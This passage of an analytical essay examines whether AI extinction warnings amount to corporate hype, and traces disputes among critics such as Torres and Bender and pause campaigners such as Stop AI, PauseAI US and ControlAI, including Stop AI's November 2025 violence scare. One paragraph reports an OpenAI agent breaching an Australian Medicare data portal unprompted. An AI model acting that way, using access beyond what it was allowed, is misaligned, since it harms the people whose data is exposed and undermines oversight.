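The timing Benthall points to has a simpler explanation, which he partly gives himself when he notes that the companies' products are taking off. Better models make shares easier to sell and also frighten researchers, so share sales and warnings would coincide even if nobody planned it. Comparing how much money companies raise after prominent warnings with how much they raise after releasing new models would help to separate the explanations. Coxon's resignation fits the advertising theory poorly, since he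 gave up shares by leaving when he did.

Benthall has a better argument about where the alarm is directed. He writes risk as *R* = *H* × *E* × *V*, where *H* is the hazard, *E* is the value of what is exposed to it, and *V* is how vulnerable that is. In one popular scenario, AI helps somebody design a virus that kills everyone, so the hazard is the virus. Anyone worried about this should demand more money for epidemiology at least as loudly as they demand rules for AI, and Benthall finds it odd that the alarm is all about AI. The complaint is not entirely fair to effective altruist funders, who have paid for work on pandemics for years. It also does not apply to MIRI's argument, in which the hazard is an ASI acting on its own.

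### From a warning to weak rules

Warnings might also help the companies by shifting the blame. In the May 2026 podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, Bender and Hanna (2026) discussed a panel that Sanders had hosted with Max Tegmark, the AI researcher David Krueger and two Chinese scientists. Maréchal objected to the panel's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons. She said that nobody talks about a bomb as if it made its own decisions, whereas the panellists put the danger in the AI itself and so obscured the people who build and profit from it. Hanna similarly complained that Krueger warned about systems acting independently but said little about the officials and managers who give them access to critical systems.

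One company leader's proposal is just what a hype critic would expect. Hassabis has said that humanity is standing in the foothills of the singularity, but he asked for a standards body for leading AI developers, modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. henryaj calls the idea "pretty milquetoast", since the companies would choose whether to submit their models for assessment.

The theory fits less well with SB 1047, a Californian bill of 2024 that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. Konstantinou cites it as an example of companies calling for regulation and then resisting it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. The companies' opposition makes their own warnings look insincere. But the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, had co-sponsored the bill through its political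 arm. If warnings reliably led to weak rules, the companies would not have needed to lobby against it.

Sanders's case fits even less well with the claim that the warnings help the companies. Bender, Hanna and Maréchal were dismayed that he had taken the warnings seriously. Less than five months after the panel, he and Casar announced their bill for a permanent ban. The panel may not have caused this, because Sanders was already worried. Still, a politician who believed the warnings proposed some of the harshest rules any AI company has faced.

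A ban on superintelligence would cost the companies a great deal. Maréchal puts SpaceX's market value at more than $2 trillion, and the ban would forbid part of what the company told investors it would soon deliver. Firms sometimes welcome regulation that hurts their smaller rivals more, but it is harder to see why one would want its most ambitious product outlawed. Wallens herself points out that asking for regulation or oversight is different from asking companies to dismantle their systems. By that standard, Stop AI is not helping the companies, because it wants governments to destroy existing models.

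### What AI did in 2026

Some versions of the charge assume that the powerful AI described in the warnings is imaginary. In the May episode, Bender said she thought superintelligence would never arrive. When Krueger described AI's rapid progress, Hanna objected that high test scores may be a poor measure of how well AI does real work. Bender added that a model that had scored 93.9 per cent on one coding test might have been trained on the answers. In September, Newport wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI were not able to create superintelligent AI.

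In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Leaked answers can't explain this, because there was no earlier proof for Claude to have memorised. A computer checked every step of the new proof. Alpöge guided the approach but said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof doesn't show that Newport is wrong about superintelligence, since a system can prove one theorem without being superhuman at everything, but it makes it very hard to argue that the companies' products have no real capabilities.

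AI systems have also done damage without being told to. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not find out until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A company that regarded danger as good publicity would have had no reason to let three months pass. But the breach also supports Maréchal's complaint, because people at OpenAI built and released the agent, and they should answer for it.

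An accurate warning about AI could attract investors, just as a car's true top speed can attract buyers. The events of 2026 are therefore a serious problem for Bender and Hanna, who think the danger is part of a con, but much less of a problem for Becker and Marcus, whose main concern is what the warnings do for the companies.

### Limits that the companies propose

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that the two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

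They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of about ten, and better models have lower scores. Four days later Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's figures and offered to collaborate. But he warned in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

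A hype critic could easily reply that the proposal implies OpenAI's products will soon be so much cleverer than people that the world needs to ration them, a flattering claim for OpenAI to make. The proposal also would not restrict OpenAI until the companies agreed on a limit that affected one of its models. Given the history of DeepMind's conditions, critics have good reason to wait and see.

However, the hype account does not easily explain why a company would suggest limits on its best product. Vaguer warnings would have advertised AI just as well without giving journalists a promise to hold OpenAI to. Altman and Brockman are also not alone, since henryaj writes that the heads of nearly every leading AI company now want an international agreement to slow or pause development. The simplest test of OpenAI's sincerity is whether it holds back a finished model because the safeguards are not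 ready, or supports a law that would force it to, since either would be expensive enough to count as evidence.

### Company leaders and outside campaigners

The charge of deliberate hype fits company leaders much better than campaigners. A chief executive who persuades people that AI is immensely powerful may raise more money, and can keep selling it while the warnings circulate. Musk, for example, told Page that AI would destroy humanity and then helped to found two companies that build it.

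Bender and Hanna's case against Bourgon is weaker. MIRI depends on donations, and alarming predictions may well attract donors, so he has a motive to exaggerate. But the donations pay for a campaign to stop the companies. Bender and Hanna also write that nearly all "doomers" consider AI development a net good. This was a reasonable description of many people who signed statements in 2023, and Bourgon does hope for a superintelligence that people can steer, but it doesn't fit someone who locks OpenAI's doors.

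In the podcast, Bender conceded that Krueger sounded as though he was holding the companies responsible, and suggested that this was how he and others had won Sanders over. Maréchal called Sanders's reasoning the fallacy that "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". She thought he was right that the technology industry is awful, but wrong to side with effective altruists because they were quarrelling with it. This argument is about whom progressives should trust. It does not show that Krueger's warnings help the companies and, if anything, assumes that his side is against them.

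Accidental hype is harder to rule out, because Yudkowsky's early warnings did inspire people to build AGI. The effect of a warning depends largely on its audience. In 2010 his audience was small, technically skilled and close to rich investors, and some of its members could start a company. Sanders's audience is mostly voters, who can't build an AGI but can elect people who would ban it. Investors can watch the same video, though, and campaigners sometimes make claims that would appeal to them. Krueger, for example, told the panel that superintelligence would be the most significant event in all of human history.

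## Torres's support for Stop AI

By November 2025, according to Transformer, Torres was one of the most prominent supporters of Stop AI. The group warns of extinction, as do Yudkowsky and Soares, whom Torres has attacked. Torres had appeared on the first episode of the group's podcast and posted a photograph of themselves in a "Stop AI" T-shirt. Until shortly before Transformer's article came out, their X handle also included a stop-sign emoji, which many of the group's supporters use.

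Torres's support is better evidence that they see Stop AI as an ally than a friendly remark would be, because they publicly backed the group and promoted it to their audience. Torres isn't known to have joined the group in blocking doors.

### Why Stop AI passes

Torres and Stop AI agree on the main point, that nobody should ever build ASI. During a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in September 2025, Stop AI co-founder Guido Reichstadter explained the group's founding principle, that superintelligence is "inherently too dangerous of a technology ever to be built" (*Day 16 hunger strike Guido Reichstader interviewed*). In its proposal, Stop AI calls AI safety "an illusion" and rejects even the argument that people should build AGI to cure cancer or fix the climate. So the group has no plan for a later, aligned ASI, the part of MIRI's position that Torres objects to.

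Torres complains that people who warn of extinction ignore those whom AI is already hurting, but Stop AI addresses present harms too. One of its examples is an insurer whose system wrongly rejects claims because of a customer's race, age or sex. Stop AI would also let members of a profession vote to keep an AI tool out of their work, and it objects to companies training models on the work of writers, actors and artists.

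The two also have opponents in common. At the effective altruism conference, a Stop AI protester called one of the speakers, Neil Buddy Shah, a murderer. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Two months later, Transformer reports, a protester shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio, whom Gebru had already placed in the TESCREAL bundle.

But Stop AI and Torres criticize Yudkowsky for somewhat different reasons. On why Yudkowsky had not joined the hunger strike, Reichstadter said, "People can find many different reasons not to do things." That complaint is about courage, while Torres's is about posthumans and would stand even if Yudkowsky joined the strike.

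Since Stop AI suits Torres in all these ways, we can't tell from their support which mattered most. Hostility to effective altruists was probably not enough. ControlAI devotes more than 500 words of its strategy to criticising Open Philanthropy, the main funder of AI safety, but Torres is not known to have supported it in the same way. The permanent ban is the most likely reason, because Torres demanded one in their review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

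### What the founders feared

Stop AI grew out of a "No AGI" hashtag on social media. Nothing known about its founders, Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, suggests that they want a posthuman civilisation. Reichstadter, a father of two, held a two-week hunger strike over climate change in 2022 and then spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. He told Morgan that he first thought about dangerous AI in college, and that ChatGPT made the fear concrete. Kirchner had been a delivery driver and an electrical technician, according to City Journal, a conservative magazine hostile to the group.

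Both men feared extinction intensely. According to City Journal, the group's website called for a ban "to prevent human extinction in 1-3 years". At a protest recorded for KALW's *Finding faith in the fight against artificial super intelligence* (2026), Kirchner shouted that anyone guilty of trying to build ASI should stand trial for the attempted murder of everybody on Earth. His friends told Morgan that the thought of AI harming his sister was consuming him.

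Matthew Hall, known as Yakko, who became the group's leader in the autumn of 2025, came to the same fear in a different way. He had been an atheist for most of his life before he quit his job, lived on the street for a time and turned to Catholicism. A priest advised him to look for community, and he found Stop AI at about the time Pope Leo began to speak about AI. Hall told KALW that an ASI would care about human politics as much as people care about a conflict between two anthills. Torres uses almost the same comparison. Hall doesn't despair, though, because he believes God wants humanity to succeed. He also said that the members agreed on the threat of extinction but not on everything else.

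Torres therefore supported people who warned of extinction at least as forcefully as Yudkowsky does and expected it sooner. This is strong evidence that Torres does not object to fearing extinction. Yudkowsky differs from these campaigners in the future he hopes for.

Torres's support for Stop AI also shows that, in practice, Torres does not count people as TESCREALists just because they have borrowed ideas or old acquaintances from the movement. Torres wore the group's T-shirt even though Stop AI has such ties. The group cites Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* for its definition of superintelligence. It also describes an AI that redesigns itself until it becomes a "digital AI god", an idea that Bostrom and Yudkowsky did much to spread. One of its organisers explained its October 2024 sit-in at OpenAI's gate on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024).

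Stop AI warned that AGI might arrive within a year or two, whereas Torres wrote in October 2025 that ASI was nowhere near. So Torres can overlook a forecast they consider badly wrong if the forecaster wants a permanent ban. Emily Bender probably couldn't, because she objects to the exaggerated forecast itself.

### November 2025

The most serious test of Torres's support came in November 2025. Most of what is known about the quarrel inside Stop AI comes from Hall and his colleagues, because Kirchner disappeared soon afterwards.

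Morgan reports that Kirchner was apparently frustrated that the group was moving away from its more radical message, and stormed out of a planning meeting. He later returned and asked for access to the group's money. Hall says he refused, and that Kirchner hit him several times in the head and told him "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Kirchner later apologised, but Stop AI expelled him. When he missed a court date, a member of the group called the police to say he might be a danger to people at AI companies.

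OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. According to Goldman, callers had told the police that Kirchner was threatening to go to several of the offices and "murder people". But members of Stop AI told Morgan that they knew of no specific threats. City Journal added that it was unclear whether a man a caller reported near one of the offices was Kirchner. Some reports say he was trying to buy a weapon. Stop AI wrote only that the colleague he assaulted feared he might get one, in a statement reproduced in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026.

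Stop AI wrote that Kirchner had "betrayed our core values", and it warned both the AI companies and the police. Torres also denounced Kirchner's actions. Even City Journal credited the group with raising the alarm.

The group had pledged in its proposal never to turn violent and to condemn anyone who did. But the reasons it gave for nonviolence were mostly practical. It cited research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, according to which peaceful campaigns succeed about twice as often as armed ones and hardly ever fail once 3.5 per cent of the population takes part. In the United States that would be about 12 million people. The research was about overthrowing governments, so it is weak evidence about campaigns to ban a technology.

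A practical reason for nonviolence is also least persuasive to someone who expects everyone to be dead within three years and sees no sign of 12 million people. Stop AI wrote in the same proposal that criminal records don't matter "if we're all dead", and it is not obvious why that reasoning would apply only to trespassing. The group's new leaders seem to have noticed this weakness. At a vigil outside San Francisco City Hall at the end of 2025, they prayed for the people who work at AI companies and called their lives "sacred and important too". That belief is a reason to avoid violence even when peaceful protest is failing.

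### Torres's warning about force

Earlier in 2025 Torres had predicted something like this, but from the AI safety community. Torres warned that nobody should be surprised if its members began to discuss "the use of force, military strikes, or targeted killings" to prevent AGI, and mostly blamed Yudkowsky's writing.

The warning conflates government force with individual violence. Yudkowsky wants governments to enforce a treaty, by bombing a data centre if necessary. That policy is frightening, but it differs from one man deciding to attack a company's staff, which is what Stop AI feared in November.

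The person at the centre of that scare came from the group Torres supported, and he is not known to have shared any of the TESCREAL hopes for the future. If his beliefs contributed, it was probably through his certainty that AI was about to kill everyone. Stop AI was spreading the same fear, with an earlier date, when Torres went on its podcast, though Torres could reply, perhaps rightly, that the certainty came from Yudkowsky. Remmelt Ellen, who advises Stop AI, saw a lesson for his own side and asked people to stop saying that AGI might kill everyone by 2027.

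The case of one man under great strain is weak evidence, but the question came up again in April 2026, when a 20-year-old man allegedly tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home. Stop AI said he had never been a member but had joined its public forum months earlier and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone answered with a firm yes, and he stopped posting. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long followed these groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it wrong to blame such acts on the mere existence of protest groups. He pointed out that the Luddites turned to violence after people ignored their concerns. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five co-leaders, said the group gives people "something other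 than violence to do".

### Whether the support continued

Transformer still counted Torres among Stop AI's supporters a week after the lockdown. Torres had removed the emoji from their handle by then, but Transformer does not link the removal to Kirchner, and Torres may have had other reasons for it. Torres is not known to have renewed or withdrawn their support since.

The group itself has changed. Reichstadter left in August 2025 amid internal disputes, according to Morgan, though Stop AI says it removed him. Wynd Kaufmyn, one of the leaders who have moved its message away from doom, met the founders at a pro-Palestine protest and describes her own motives as anti-establishment and anti-fascist. According to Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026), a jury convicted her of trespassing and two other offences, and her jail term in August 2026 was due to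 last about a week. If anything, Torres has more in common with the group now than when they wore its T-shirt. Torres has also kept arguing in 2026 that nobody should build ASI, so a break with the group would have to be about its conduct, not its demand.

### Gebru, DAIR and talking to the other side

Torres's support for Stop AI does not mean that others who use the acronym TESCREAL support the group. Neither Gebru nor DAIR is known to have given similar support to Stop AI or any other group that wants a halt. Alex Hanna, DAIR's research director, might well object to Stop AI. She criticised David Krueger's warnings for saying little about the people responsible, and Stop AI's account of an AI that redesigns itself is open to the same criticism. Gebru has more reason to sympathise, since the group wants to destroy the general-purpose models that she considers untestable, but that is an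 inference from her paper.

Torres is also willing to talk to people in AI safety whom they oppose. In *Émile P. Torres and I discuss where we agree and disagree*, an episode of the AI safety podcast *Consistently Candid*, Hastings-Woodhouse set out to find common ground as well as disagreements, and Torres explained why they oppose both "doomers" and accelerationists. Torres had covered similar ground with the journalist Robert Wright in December 2023, in a conversation whose topics, as listed by Nonzero, included where Torres stands on "the AI doomer spectrum". These conversations were much friendlier than shouting at Bengio, but they did not amount to an alliance, and Torres has continued to attack the field since.

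In November 2026 Torres was working on their own organisation, an anti-TESCREAL institute that had no name or website yet, and was asking readers to fund it. They thought the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections had made it much easier to influence young progressives entering Congress, and wanted to warn them about "the dangerous ideologies" behind the attempt to build a "Digital God".

Such an institute could help the campaigns for a halt by persuading legislators to delete the exit clause from a ban, which would make the ban stronger. But it could also hurt them, because a bill could lose votes it needs if the staff convince legislators that anyone who warns about superintelligence belongs to a dangerous movement. Torres would have to choose between these approaches the first time a congressional office asks whether to meet MIRI too.

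## How halt advocates answer the critics

Halt advocates rarely reply to Gebru or Torres by name, but they have said a good deal about effective altruism and the AI companies, some of it as harsh as anything Torres has written. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US calls Anthropic the "final boss" and thinks that people who build superintelligence may one day stand trial for it.

### Elmore's break with effective altruism

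Elmore has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and came to AI through effective altruism. She told Liron Shapira why she left the movement in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, an episode of his podcast *Doom Debates*. Early on, she had asked why nobody talked to the public about dangerous AI. People told her that the subject sounded too weird and that the community should fix the problem itself. When polls in 2023 showed that most American adults would support a six-month pause, she expected effective altruists and Rationalists to seize the opportunity. They didn't, so she left.

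PauseAI US promoted Yudkowsky and Soares's book with launch events in several cities, but people on LessWrong seemed to Elmore more excited about critiques of the book than about the book itself. The site's team responded that LessWrong exists to share new ideas, not to promote books. Elmore already had other grievances, but she called this episode "ultimately the betrayal" that made her leave. Torres, by contrast, attacked the same book as disguised eugenics.

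Elmore's other reason is much closer to Torres's. She told Shapira that some people in these communities own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI and hope their company will win and perhaps "bring in the singularity". She calls this "a coup of everyone on Earth", because nobody else would have a say. Torres likewise objects that a small group would impose its utopia on everyone. Elmore wants elected governments to decide, and has moved from San Francisco to Washington to help voters talk to their representatives.

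It would still be a stretch to call her a convert like Torres. She said alignment research "wasn't my thing" and that the danger of AI was never part of her identity. Nothing in the interview suggests she ever wanted a posthuman civilisation, so she may have had no such hope to give up.

Dropping the name "effective altruist" is much weaker evidence than a quarrel like Elmore's. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of people who once used the name and now say only that they work on AI safety, partly because a niche ideology is awkward when building political alliances. They may have changed only their vocabulary. Dario Amodei now denies any link to effective altruism, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), although he is considered a key figure in its early days. Elmore pointed out that Amodei was among the first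 hundred people to sign Giving What We Can, the movement's pledge to donate a share of income.

### ControlAI and Evitable

ControlAI has quarrelled with the AI safety establishment too, as its long criticism of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) suggests, but its reasons are nearly the opposite of the critics'. Gabriel Alfour devised ControlAI's strategy, the Direct Institutional Plan. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) argues that most politicians and ordinary people have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. He says AI policy organisations act as though the hard part were persuasion, and so they worry about looking respectable. He wants them to make sure their staff mention extinction when they talk to politicians.

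ControlAI has moved further from the critics on how much the safety field should talk about extinction, even though it has fallen out with effective altruism's main AI funder. Bender and Hanna think the field talks about extinction too much, while Alfour thinks it doesn't talk about it enough.

The case of David Krueger, one of the researchers on Sanders's panel, is harder to judge. He teaches at the University of Montreal and founded Evitable, which, according to Transformer, aims to "inform and organize the public" about large-scale risks from AI. In August 2026 he called for moratoriums and rejected the idea that superintelligence is inevitable, an idea Torres once believed and now also rejects. He said in Democracy Now!'s *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI* (2026), "We just don't know how to build it safely. End of story."

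Krueger is not known to have broken with effective altruism, and founding an organisation does not show that he has. His stated reason for a moratorium would no longer apply if someone found a way to build superintelligence safely. His position is therefore closer to MIRI's than to Torres's, at least until he says whether he would want it built in that case.

### Williams and Torres compared

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the online magazine AI Frontiers published an attack on effective altruism by Connor Williams (2026), *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*. Williams argues that the movement has grown too close to the AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and that humanists should take the lead instead.

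Two months earlier, Torres (2026) had made a similar complaint about the companies in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calling Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and warning that the share sale would bring the movement billions of dollars. But Williams thinks that ties to the industry make effective altruists unfit to stop it, while Torres, who considers the movement a dangerous cult, fears what it will do with the money.

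There is plenty of evidence for the connection itself. Elmore mentioned that Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who used to head Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic too. An academic chapter, *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, describes a tension in AI-risk philanthropy between making AI safer and advancing highly capable AI through the leading labs. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Employees and early backers who hold shares can now donate far more than before, although the money raised does not itself go to effective altruist causes. At least some of these shareholders would probably be reluctant to support a law that made their shares worthless.

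Williams and Torres also differ over who counts as wanting to replace humanity. Williams objects to handing the future to AI. Torres shares that objection but also objects to people who hope to become posthuman themselves, for instance by uploading their minds, and complains that talk of "successionism" excuses them. An effective altruist who fears an AI takeover but hopes to live on as an upload would escape Williams's charge as stated, but not Torres's. Williams's wording is also milder, since a movement can be "too open" to a view that most of its members don't hold.

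One recent proposal from inside effective altruism gives Williams some support. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, which began as a memo for one of the movement's coordination meetings, argues that effective altruists should take on "the mission of making the transition to a post-AGI society go well". This would include work on the welfare of AI systems and on the danger that a few people will seize power. People can prepare for AGI without wanting it, as they do for earthquakes. Unlike earthquakes, though, AGI might be preventable, and a movement devoted to the transition would have less time for preventing it.

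Torres might welcome humanist leadership as a remedy, having some sympathy for the view that the human species is valuable in itself. But Torres wants a ban with no exit clause, and a humanist could still support including one.

Like Williams, Dan Hendrycks is a writer in AI safety who sounds like Torres. His *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) warned that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. Torres makes much the same charge, but against AI safety as a whole rather than certain people in the companies. Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety also led the MisAnthropic Statement, which criticised Anthropic's risk-taking, was published the day before the share sale and has more than 1,000 signatories. A sceptic could answer that Hendrycks has advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, and that opposing one AI company is not the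 same as opposing them all. Still, his article is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone in AI safety accepts the TESCREAL picture of the future.

### Techno-optimists who want a pause

Other campaigners have not broken with techno-optimism and see no reason to. When Transformer published its guide to the protest groups in November 2025, PauseAI supporters complained in the comments about the label "anti-AI", and Transformer added a note that not all the groups oppose all AI. One supporter quoted PauseAI's FAQ, which claims that most people in the organisation "consider themselves techno-optimists". The FAQ also says that many of them work in AI development and found it painful to accept that AI might be an existential risk. Another commenter insisted that PauseAI is "anti-AGI", which they said is completely different from "anti-AI".

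That distinction should please Gebru and Torres, who want engineers to build well-scoped AI systems instead of trying to build AGI. Techno-optimism is also not the same as the TESCREAL worldview. Under Torres's 2026 definition, a person who loves gadgets and expects AI to cure diseases, but is horrified by the thought of a posthuman successor, is not a TESCREAList.

People's jobs matter more here than their feelings about technology. An engineer who trains a model to spot crop disease contributes little or nothing to AGI. One who improves general-purpose models at OpenAI is part of the AGI project, even if they march with PauseAI or hate technology. The FAQ doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of AI development.

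Shapira is an awkward case in between. Shapira belongs to PauseAI US but enthuses about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and owns Google shares, expecting AI to make investors rich for a while before it kills everyone. A Claude subscription gives Anthropic revenue, and buying Google shares from another investor helps to hold up their price, though Google receives nothing directly. Both effects are tiny, and Shapira's podcast, which campaigns for a treaty against the companies, probably outweighs them. Elmore, who sometimes uses language models herself, objected instead that owning a stake in the bad future is "morally corrupting", presumably because people who profit from each year without a halt may find it easier to wait another year.

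Wanting a pause while liking technology does not make someone part of the AGI project, but it may predict what they would support later. If scientists announced that they had solved alignment, a techno-optimist would probably be among the first to want the ban lifted, and Torres has reason to care about that.

### Distant hopes and a present ban

Halt advocates reply that a ban on ASI stops everyone from building it, including any supporters of the ban who would like an ASI eventually. Those supporters' hopes do not change what the ban does while it is in force, so someone who wants ASI stopped today has no reason to turn them away.

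Elmore comes closest to making this argument. She compares the AI race to a speeding train with no brakes and asks why anyone wouldn't stop it first. "Maybe we restart it and we go somewhere cool eventually," she told Shapira. She was arguing against safety researchers who resist a pause, not against Torres, but her reasoning implies that people should support a pause whether they hope for AGI or dread it. Konstantinou made much the same case for a broad coalition. Elmore's argument also does not depend on doom being nearly certain. She puts the chance of disaster at 50 to 60 per cent, far below Yudkowsky's 99.5, and still considers the risk intolerable.

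The reply is convincing about a vote held today but less convincing about the text of the law, because somebody has to decide when the ban ends. Suppose the law lets an expert panel lift it once superintelligence is "safe". Panel members who have looked forward to ASI all their lives might accept weaker evidence than members who fear it, even if both groups are honest. The supporters' hopes would then affect how long the ban lasted, and Torres would be right to ask about them before the panel met.

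Elmore's partial answer is to leave the decision to elected governments. She also has a similar suspicion of safety researchers at Anthropic, because they talk about reaching the next era safely and not about who will control it. But they also refuse to stop AGI development, and she can fault them for that without knowing what they hope for. MIRI does want to stop it, so Elmore treats it as an ally despite having little patience with its founder.

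### Where the idea came from

Another reply is that the fear of ASI can be correct even though it developed among people who wanted to build one. Shapira defends MIRI in this way, saying that it went from wanting to build ASI to working only on the theory of alignment, and then to wanting nobody to build it. Shapira was answering people who dismiss Yudkowsky as bitter or as a Luddite, and argued that someone can look at a problem, find it "ridiculously hard" and retreat.

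Yudkowsky's history may even count slightly in his favour, since someone who gives up a cherished plan because it looks too dangerous is a more credible witness than someone who disliked it from the start. Elmore recalled that the word "Luddite" hurt people at MIRI because being futurists "was their whole identity", and she thinks this delayed their support for a treaty.

But this reply mostly fails to answer Torres, who already accepts that an uncontrollable ASI would probably kill everyone and uses MIRI's history as evidence of what its founders want. Shapira's account fits that reading quite well, because Yudkowsky became more pessimistic about the means at each stage, and Shapira mentions no change in the goal. Elmore said that both MIRI and PauseAI US think there might someday be a way to build a superintelligence that benefits people. The reply works better against a critic who uses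 the ties test and treats a campaigner's old friends or funders as a reason to ignore the campaigner's arguments.

Some safety researchers also think the field's origins deserve more attention than this reply gives them. In a survey of 17 prominent experts, Daniel Filan, now a researcher at the evaluation group METR, remarked that if people who were very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes this along with respondents' complaints that the field was too insular. Filan's comparison isn't evidence about whether ASI is dangerous, but it does give outsiders a reason to check the field's plans carefully.

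### Who supports a ban

Halt advocates can also point to their supporters. If most people who want a pause have never held the TESCREAL ideology, the demand isn't a TESCREAL one, whoever thought of it first. Elmore told Shapira that 60 to 80 per cent of the public support PauseAI US, depending on which part of its platform a pollster asks about. Brennan had already objected that even an effective altruist can fear AI without being a transhumanist, and most of the public aren't effective altruists. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, wrote that everyone was suddenly talking about existential risk, formerly a "fringe obsession of Bay Area rationalists".

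John Sherman is one such supporter. He spent decades in television and video production in Baltimore and, he told Transformer, "didn't know anything about AI" until he came across Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time*. He now runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction. Sherman got his fear from Yudkowsky, but he is not known to share Yudkowsky's hopes for beings of light. Elmore says she still hears every day of people who join PauseAI because they read Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

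The argument is sound for the public at large but weaker for the organised campaign. Elmore and Soares both spoke at Stop the AI Race, a rally outside Anthropic's offices in March 2026. At most a couple of hundred people came, and Transformer described them as mostly men and nearly all white. One sign alluded to "consistently candid", a phrase OpenAI's board used when it dismissed Altman in 2023. Few passers-by would have understood the reference. Even if most supporters of a pause have never heard of Extropianism, the people who write the campaign's slogans may have.

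The polls are also a weaker endorsement than they look. In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. If that poll is right, many people who favour a pause are probably thinking of jobs, surveillance or their children. That helps Elmore show that they aren't TESCREALists, but she can't assume they would accept the sacrifices that MIRI thinks a treaty might require.

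### Allies over present harms

The AI safety movement is divided over whether to recruit those people by campaigning on their own concerns. Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing alliances at the advocacy group Humans First, wants to start with what people already feel. McCoy says they may worry most about losing their jobs, but that "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. McCoy thinks protests about jobs, surveillance and data centres will draw crowds that a protest about extinction never could, and regards these issues as symptoms of a problem that also worries people in AI safety, which is that a few billionaires are gathering enormous power with nobody to restrain them.

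Sherman agrees for more tactical reasons. He told Transformer that extinction is still his main concern, but "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". Akshyae Singh, who co-founded a training programme for people who make AI safety videos, adds an argument that Gebru might have made. Singh grew up in India and doubts that a small, homogeneous group can design a solution that benefits people who had no voice in it.

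Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks a popular movement would be a mistake. He fears that AI safety would become an "omnicause", a bundle of everybody's grievances, and that legislators would then pass the popular parts and drop the provisions against extinction. Moratoriums on data centres can attract popular support without being good policy. If the campaign were clumsy, the field might also lose its reputation for expertise, which Leicht counts among its main assets. Stop AI's demands show how legislators could end up passing only the popular parts, since a law against AI-generated images would please many artists but do nothing to prevent an ASI.

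Leicht worries that present harms will push extinction off the agenda, which reverses the critics' argument that talk of extinction crowds out present harms. But if Seismic's poll is accurate, the public pays little attention to extinction anyway, and McCoy points out that Congress will respond to whichever groups turn up. Including present harms therefore seems the better choice for a campaign that needs votes. If Alfour is right that politicians have simply never heard about extinction risk, campaigners could instead tell them about it directly.

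Halt advocates can ally with workers or parents without winning over the critics who speak up for them. Unions backed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, for instance, but it did not persuade Gebru or Torres. Content moderators in Nairobi, who see traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour, could likewise join a campaign for a pause whatever Gebru thought of it. If halt advocates also wanted the critics' support, a clause on the treatment of such workers would be an obvious place to start.

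Elmore also disagrees with Bender about the facts. When Shapira asked about the "Ed Zitron, Emily Bender crowd", people who think the companies greatly exaggerate what AI can do, Elmore answered that what they say is "just not true". Yet she was angrier at people who expect doom and happily go on using the products. She attributes much of the argument about whether AI works to a culture war over whether the technology industry deserves its power. She said that PauseAI US takes in members with all kinds of concerns, and that those who arrive thinking AI is weak tend to stop saying so after a while. So a follower of Bender would be welcome, though Elmore evidently expects to change their mind.

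### Why PauseAI US keeps away from Stop AI

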